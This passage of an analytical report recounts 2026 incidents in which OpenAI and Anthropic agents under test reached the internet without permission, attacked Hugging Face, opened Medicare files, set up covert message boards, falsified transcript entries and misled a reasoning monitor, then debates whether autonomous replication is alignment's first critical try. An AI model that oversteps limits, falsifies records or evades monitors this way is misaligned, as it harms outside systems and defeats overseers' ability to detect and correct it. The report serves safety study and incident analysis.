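| Claude Mythos 5 | To retrieve the hidden data | None reported, though 15 systems installed its package | Anthropic, searching transcripts | Found after the run | The run ended |
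| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | None reported | Anthropic, in the same search | Found after the runs | The runs ended |
| Anthropic's research model | The same | None reported | Anthropic, in the same search | Found after the run | The agent stopped itself |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | None reported | Anthropic, in a later search | About seven months | The run ended |

No case in the table was a self-exfiltration. Neither company reports that an agent copied a model's weights or started a model on an outside machine, which is consistent with Sourbut's description of full escape as hypothetical. The OpenAI agents left programs on Hugging Face's servers that collected new instructions from outside and gave the agents a way back in, but the model doing the planning stayed on OpenAI's computers.

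It is debatable whether the July agents were a rogue deployment in METR's sense. OpenAI had not authorised what they were doing, but it had started them, was paying for their hardware, and could stop them by ending the tests.

When OpenAI staff rebuilt the package server on 6 July, they closed the routes that the agents had been using, but two days later agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. OpenAI points out that it had trained these agents' model while the earlier message board existed. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access.

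No model had copied itself in either case. The second group of agents inherited what the first had learned, as later generations did in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. Shutting down every agent is therefore not enough if their files remain or the next model has learned the same habits in training.

METR's conclusion from the spring still holds after these events, with a qualification. OpenAI contained most of the activity within days of starting a serious investigation on 19 July, and nothing suggests that the agents could have resisted. But the agents had been communicating without permission since 12 May, and for those more than two months there was no high-priority investigation for them to evade.

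### What the companies stopped and changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. It also moved copies of that model family into restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys. The company reported no effect on the availability of its products.

Tests of this kind are hard to make safe because developers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the model may be at its most dangerous during the test. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI added the instructions and software used in its commercial coding product, and the tendency to attack outside systems fell to under 1% of its previous level. This is reassuring for customers, but it also shows that little of the restraint came from the model itself.

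OpenAI has since restricted research systems' access to the internet and now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines. It is extending its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to cover training and testing, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

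The company calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind of behaviour, because developers know what to look for after an incident. The rule about pausing may matter more than the speed of the alert, because on 27 June staff already had an alert, understood where it came from and let the tests continue.

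Anthropic added the new failures to its pre-release tests, including an exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted systems. It isolated its test environments more strictly and set conditions for outside partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. It also gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

In its tests, new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. METR had cited readable reasoning as a reason to think monitoring would work, but in this case the reasoning misled the monitor.

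### The cases that are missing from the record

Some of the evidence comes from records that the agents tried to alter. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests of a technique, aimed at the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. OpenAI and Wijk's team agree that there was no large-scale concealment, but Wijk's team could not rule out alterations it had missed.

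METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. METR says routine monitoring could have caught all 44, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

That finding partly reflects how cases get onto the list. The list could not include incidents that left no evidence, and METR acknowledges that companies may have failed to report, or failed to catch, incidents much more severe than those listed. Of the 24 cases from public sources, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects Anthropic's openness more than its models' behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants every company to log such incidents systematically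 and open the worst to outside investigators.

Anthropic made the most thorough search for incidents it had missed. After the fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic's search found all four known incidents, which is substantial evidence that its records do not contain many more like them. But four successes are too few to show that the search catches nearly every incident. A search with a 50% chance of catching each one would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it searched, and a different kind of breach might be harder to recognise. AISI has separately reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not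 yet assessed that incident.

Developers can be slow to discover that an agent exceeded its limits, even when they hold complete records. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for seven months. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI did not learn of it until August, six to eleven weeks later.

If a rogue replica ran on someone else's hardware, its developer would have no transcript to search. But the replica would keep using a processor and sending traffic for as long as it ran, whereas the January agent had long since stopped. The absence of any known replica is therefore stronger evidence against a large, long-running population than against a small or recent one.

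OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers 12 days after they regained internet access on 8 July, and 55 days after agents first got online through the package server. These delays would have mattered much more if the agents had been able to copy themselves. If one agent had escaped and the number of copies had doubled every week, there would have been about three after 12 days and about 230 after 55.

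## Whether replication is the first critical test of alignment

After the breaches of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped the agents, searched their records and changed how they test and isolate their models. They could do this because the models were still running on computers the companies controlled. After a failure at a first critical try, nobody would be able to make that kind of repair.

### What makes a try critical

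Yudkowsky treats the need to get alignment right on the first critical try as the main source of danger from AI. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that a failure with a sufficiently dangerous system would leave no chance to try again. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, and he thinks that people with a hundred years and unlimited retries would find out which ideas work.

Suppose an alignment method has a 30% chance of working each time somebody tries it. Ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰), even if nobody learns anything from the failures. If the first failure prevents any further attempts, the chance stays at 30%.

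Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restate the claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers have to do all their work before an AI becomes able to overpower humanity, and that the work has to remain effective afterwards. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair.

The argument requires both that nobody can correct the failure and that earlier systems never faced the same conditions, which makes their good behaviour a poor guide. Either condition alone is much less alarming, because new conditions are an ordinary engineering problem when failures can be corrected, and people can rehearse when failure is final but the conditions are familiar. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* gives the Moon landing as an example of something difficult that people got right the first time because they had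 practised in similar situations where less was at stake. The essay adds that having only one chance is not very worrying without some reason to expect failure.

Yudkowsky lists several kinds of system that would count as dangerous. The one closest to a replicator gets onto the internet without permission and then builds something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack. An agent that only copies itself is not on the list, so anyone who thinks replication alone is the first critical try needs a further argument.

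### The case for replication

Some plans for handling misaligned models assume that the developer still has access to them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, proposes that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can catch and fix misaligned models, and it makes safeguards for correcting course a top priority. This plan is sensible for a model on the developer's own servers. But if an agent has copied itself to machines that nobody can find, the developer can retrain only the version it still has, while the rogue copies keep the old weights.

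Those copies all have the same flaw, and copies of one model tend to act alike, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. Among human staff, a fault that makes one employee dishonest does not usually make the others dishonest at the same time. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* allows that AI systems could disempower people without any agreement among themselves, if enough of them sought power over the same period. Copies of one misaligned model would be obvious candidates for this.

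Once nobody can instruct the agents or switch them off, what happens next depends largely on their aims. A developer may have relied on monitoring and the ability to end a run, as well as on the agents having decent motives, but after an escape only those motives and whatever limits the outside world imposes remain.

Replication arguably also meets the condition about earlier tests. An agent in a sealed test environment can't leave, and it may know that. MIRI's edition of Yudkowsky's essay argues that some problems may first appear when a system sees a real chance of succeeding against its operators. Testers can imitate such a chance, but they can't offer a real one without risking the outcome they want to prevent.

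Replication is a candidate for the *first* critical try because it requires far less ability than overpowering humanity. In an online debate in 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that an agent would have to be a decent software engineer but not an amazing one. If that level of skill is enough to make a failure permanent, the first critical try could come years before any system could overpower humanity.

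### The 2024 debate about a point of no return

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, started that debate with his post warning of an approaching "point of no return". He expected the first replicators to be stupid enough for people to stop. His warning applied only to agents that could support themselves financially, hide and resist shutdown. He gave a 60% chance that such agents would set off an irreversible process ending in a gradual loss of control.

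Segerie thought the process was irreversible, mostly for practical reasons. Once a model is on file-sharing networks, nobody can delete every copy. Shutting down the internet would stop the deliveries that feed cities. Even after a thorough clean-up, one surviving agent could start replicating again.

These reasons support the claim that rogue agents would be hard to eliminate, but not that they would become powerful. Segerie based the second claim on selection, arguing that the agents best at surviving and gathering resources would leave the most copies, so over time the population would become more capable and more inclined to protect itself.

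The AI researcher Richard Ngo, Segerie's main critic in the exchange, called this kind of evolutionary argument fairly weak. Segerie agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, but said he was also counting on open-source programmers to make models smaller, cheaper and easier to spread across many machines. That makes the prediction more plausible, but it relies on human ingenuity for much of what he had first attributed to selection.

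*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about natural selection and AI, compares ordinary AI development to the domestication of animals. People choose which systems to keep and can choose docile ones, so competition between AI systems need not produce selfish ones. The paper accepts that it would be seriously dangerous if AI systems went feral and reproduced without supervision. Autonomous replication would be exactly that, so the comparison with domestication is no reason to worry less about rogue agents.

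However, selection can act only on differences, and copies of a weights file are identical. Rogue agents could still differ in their notes, software and choice of machines. Selection among those differences might well favour agents that are hard to find, as in the earlier example of easy and hard copies, but it is much less likely to make a mediocre model highly capable.

Hjalmar Wijk, whose threshold had treated plausible resilience as a warning sign, also took part. He argued that even a concerted effort might fail to shut down every rogue agent of roughly human ability. But he did not claim that such agents would obtain 5% of the world's AI processors, or that the skills they needed to survive would be enough to let them do significant damage.

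### Permanent is not the same as catastrophic

Uuk and colleagues classify losses of control by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). They name three combinations of the two but have no name for a minor failure that nobody can end, which is where a weak replicator would belong.

| | People can end it | People cannot end it |
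|---|---|---|
| **Minor harm** | "Deviation", such as an agent that oversteps its limits until its run ends | No name; a weak replicator that survives every clean-up |
| **Severe harm** | "Bounded" loss of control, such as a destructive attack by agents that their developer then shuts down | "Strict" loss of control, such as AI systems that disempower humanity |

The Conficker worm was still on nearly a million machines six years after defenders took over the addresses it contacted, but ordinary life continued. Similarly, a few thousand weak agents that nobody could eliminate might be a lasting expense for banks and network administrators. That failure would be permanent, but not irreversible in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky, because people would still be alive and in charge, and could build the next system differently.

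Much of the 2024 disagreement makes sense in these terms. Segerie was worried about crossing into the right-hand column at all, while Ngo wanted a reason to expect severe harm. Ngo replied that a lasting nuisance, even one that killed some people, would be tiny compared with the benefits of AI. His reply has force even if one rejects his weighing of deaths against benefits. If the first replicators would stay in the top right cell, calling their release a point of no return is accurate but makes it sound much worse than it is.

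The important question is whether a population could move from minor harm to severe harm after people had lost the ability to end it.

### Weak agents and recoverable failures

Ngo thought that agents of roughly human ability were unlikely to make that move, because they would have to live on the fringes of society while legitimate companies advanced with far more computing power. He compared fear of rogue agents to fear of North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China were racing to invent something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. North Korea's programme could be a problem, but it would fall further behind as the race went on, and the two larger powers could deal with it if they managed to settle their own rivalry.

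Paul Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, gives a more general reason for hope. Christiano argues that people can learn about alignment before the critical try by running experiments, studying smaller failures and improving their methods, much as other fields do. He still thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that there will be no clear warning first.

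A serious objection to treating replication as *the* critical try is that there could be many smaller failures from which people could recover. An agent might try to copy itself during a test and fail. Another might reach an outside machine but stop when its money ran out. A third might start an outbreak of a hundred copies that companies clean up within a week. People could study what went wrong each time, so the first successful copy would be one event in a long series.

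The best reply is that a surviving agent can turn a small failure into a large one later. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) compare escaped agents to "ticking time bombs" that might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves. The paper presents rapid self-improvement as speculative. But a surviving agent could get stronger without doing any research, by installing better open-weight models as companies published them, if its hardware allowed.

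Getting stronger by installing a newer model is more plausible than self-improvement, but it also makes the early survivors less important, because anyone who wanted to start a rogue agent could install the same model on the same day. The old agents' only advantage would be what they had accumulated, such as money, stolen passwords, hidden machines and notes on what works. Those could be valuable if starting from nothing was very difficult, but if it was easy, the world would have about the same problem whether or not the early agents had survived.

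Greenblatt raised a different concern, that quite powerful rogue agents might make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20% less likely to work, for example by lowering its chance of success from 50% to 40%. The agents would not have to overpower anyone to do this. Ngo replied that governments able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to throttle rogue agents. That seems right for agents that need many new processors, but less so for small groups already running on scattered machines.

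The weakness of early agents is strong evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but weaker evidence against a delayed one. It also weakens any argument that rests only on replication being irreversible.

### An earlier test inside the developer

A misaligned agent at an AI company already has the hardware that a rogue agent would have to struggle to get, and in some cases it also helps build the next model. Clymer and colleagues describe how such an agent could divert computing power from approved experiments to its own projects, hide what was running on the company's servers, falsify the results of safety research, or plant dangerous goals in the data used to train its successor.

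They expect these dangers by the time agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, which they define as the point where the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. A company can reach this point without any agent escaping. On this view, the critical decision is to let a model do sensitive work before anyone knows whether its motives are good.

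An agent inside the company is much easier to deal with in one respect, because the company owns the machines and can cut the power. If the company knows what has happened, it can usually stop the agent, as OpenAI did in July, and then go back to an earlier model and try again.

The failure becomes permanent if the agent copies its weights outside the company, which is replication, or if it damages the company's ability to notice that anything is wrong. Suppose an agent plants a hidden goal in its successor's training data and falsifies the test that would have revealed it. People at the company could still switch off every machine, but they would see no reason to. They might give the successor more responsibility than the first agent had, and the same thing could happen with the next model.

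Internal sabotage is therefore a strong candidate for an earlier critical test, but only if agents can hide it long enough to affect later models. METR judged in spring 2026 that agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. This is only partly reassuring about sabotage, because corrupting a training set might take far fewer resources than a large deployment.

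A company would also need different safeguards for the two dangers. Strong protection for the weights does little against an agent that doesn't try to leave. Clymer and colleagues recommend tools that detect misuse of computing power inside the company, and security that prevents both people and AI systems from taking the weights out.

### A later test of overwhelming power

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* places the critical point much later, when AI systems gain what it calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. In the simplest case, a single agent could do this alone. In others, several systems would have to coordinate, or many would have to seek power around the same time. According to the essay, people should try never to let any single system reach the point where it could do this alone. The other cases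 are harder to avoid if superhuman agents work throughout the economy.

By this standard, a weak replicator is nowhere near critical. It could be impossible to remove and still have no chance of defeating humanity.

Automated AI research is also a candidate for the first critical test because, like replication, it might end the period in which people can respond to failures. Clymer and colleagues describe a threshold at which agents can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using little computing power and at most a handful of human helpers. By catastrophic they mean able to disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths. They stress that AI might never cross this threshold, since rapid improvement through software alone, with few resources, may be impossible.

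A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects AI to improve predictably until systems can do research on their own, and then to jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts the process. If that is right, evidence from earlier systems stops being useful at the jump. An agent's first replication involves no comparable jump, because the copy is exactly as capable as the original.

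Calling the last system before people lose control a "first" try is odd, because developers would have built and corrected many systems before it. "Last try" might be a better name, but whatever the name, it is still unclear how much developers would have learned about the last system from the earlier ones.

One argument for treating replication as the first critical test is that its timing could affect how the later tests go. If cheap self-improvement becomes possible in 2030 and every capable model is still on servers that somebody controls, governments and companies can at least try to decide which systems to improve and how carefully. But if rogue agents of similar ability have been running since 2028, they may be able to use the same methods without anyone's permission. Their release would have been a minor event at the time, and people might recognise its importance only later.

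This defence depends on the rogue agents still existing in 2030 and having enough hardware to use the discovery. It also depends on no company having used the discovery first to build something much stronger, whether safe or not. The claim is then no longer that replication is critical on its own, but that it is critical when combined with self-improvement, which is much closer to the example on Yudkowsky's list.

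### People who cross the line first

All of this assumes that the first serious replicator escapes because of its own aims. With open-weight models, a person may release one on purpose, as in the scenario that Guan and colleagues tested with their worm. The person can choose the model, train away its refusals and tell it to spread. If alignment failure means a model pursuing goals its operator never intended, a model that obeys this instruction is not an example of it. The outbreak would still happen even if a closed-model company had completely solved alignment.

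Such a release would test other things: how well companies secure their computers, how quickly cloud providers respond, and whether publishing that model's weights was wise. Segerie's own priority in 2024 was an international treaty against proliferation, which fits a threat from people with open-weight models better than a failure of alignment research at a few companies.

People might also move towards autonomous replication gradually and legally. Another participant in the 2024 debate pointed out that a profitable business could let its agents learn from experience, rent more servers and start new instances, while its staff kept the power to shut them down. No single step would look like an escape. The same participant argued that these authorised agents would compete for paid work until prices fell to about the cost of the computing, so rogue agents couldn't earn enough to keep running.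 The argument is good for agents that pay for their machines, but agents that steal computing power could keep running at much lower prices.

Alignment would still matter after a person released a replicating agent. That person may lose contact with the copies within hours, and after that nobody can correct how they interpret their instructions. An agent told to spread might or might not avoid a hospital's computers. People would be relying on the model's restraint, but somebody would have deliberately trained it to be less restrained, so its behavior would be a poor test of how well developers can align models.

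A series of such outbreaks would also not show whether the leading closed models are safe. Fifty worms built on open-weight models could appear before a closed model has its first real opportunity to leave. By then, the closed model's developer would know much more about how society responds to rogue agents, but it would still be testing for the first time whether its model stays when it could go. Whether a test is "first" therefore depends on whether it tests society's defences or a particular model's motives.

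### A replicator that people mostly catch

Suppose somebody releases an agent, built on an open-weight model, that spreads through poorly defended machines. It reaches 1,000 copies before companies notice. Over the next two months they remove 990 of them. The other ten run on neglected machines and occasionally make new copies. The outbreak has cost some money in fraud and stolen computing time, but nobody has been hurt.

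Defenders would learn which warning signs appeared first, which providers acted promptly, and where legal or technical obstacles delayed the clean-up. They could also study recovered copies and compare the outbreak with earlier laboratory results to see whether the tests had overestimated or underestimated the model.

They would know much less about the ten survivors, and might not even know there were ten, because people can study only the copies they catch. If the survivors differ from those copies, for example because they chose machines that attract less attention, a defence designed around the captured copies may miss them again.

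The outbreak would also not show whether a model would start spreading without being told to. Suppose instead that the agent left its developer's servers on its own initiative, and that the developer studied the recovered copies and retrained the model. The new version then makes no attempt to escape in 1,000 tests.

The retraining may have removed the tendency to escape, or it may have taught the model to try only when it expects to succeed. Suppose these explanations are equally likely before the tests and no test offers a real chance of success. A model that was waiting for a good opportunity would then reveal itself only by misjudging its chances. If it had a 0.1% chance of doing so in each test, it would still have a 37% chance of a clean record over 1,000 tests (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). After seeing the clean record, the developer should put the probability of the second explanation at about 27%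 (0.37/1.37), down from 50%.

A more capable model would make fewer mistakes. If it misjudged its chances in only one test out of 10,000, it would have a 90% chance of a clean record over the same 1,000 tests, and that record would lower the probability that it was waiting only from 50% to about 48%. Weak agents are useful to study partly because they try things that do not work. As models become more capable, a clean record becomes weaker evidence and a failure would be more serious.

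Yudkowsky makes a broader version of this argument in the essay that MIRI republished. He considers a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is, and guesses that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear only after this one. He allows that researchers could provoke later problems ahead of time in the laboratory, but this would help only if they foresaw the right problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on the more powerful system.

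The defenders' lessons about institutions and infrastructure should stay useful longer than their lessons about the agent. Any agent that runs on a large model needs processors, so arrangements for tracing suspicious customers and sharing records between companies would also help against a stronger agent. What defenders knew about the weak agent's habits would go out of date with the next model, and what they knew about its motives would carry over only if the next model had similar motives and did not behave differently once it had better options.

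People would also have to act on what they had learned. One participant in the 2024 debate was only about 60% confident that humanity would respond very cautiously, by hunting down all autonomous AI systems. He knew of no law anywhere against such a system existing, and he doubted that governments would make a major effort against agents that did not seem to be interfering with anyone. A frightening outbreak that did little damage might change that, but administrators might simply tolerate ten inconspicuous copies, as they do spam.

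Even a determined response could be too slow. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Within nine months, Claude models in the Palisade experiments went from rarely producing a working copy to usually producing one. If agents kept improving at a similar pace, several stronger generations would appear before defenders had finished preparing for the one they had studied.
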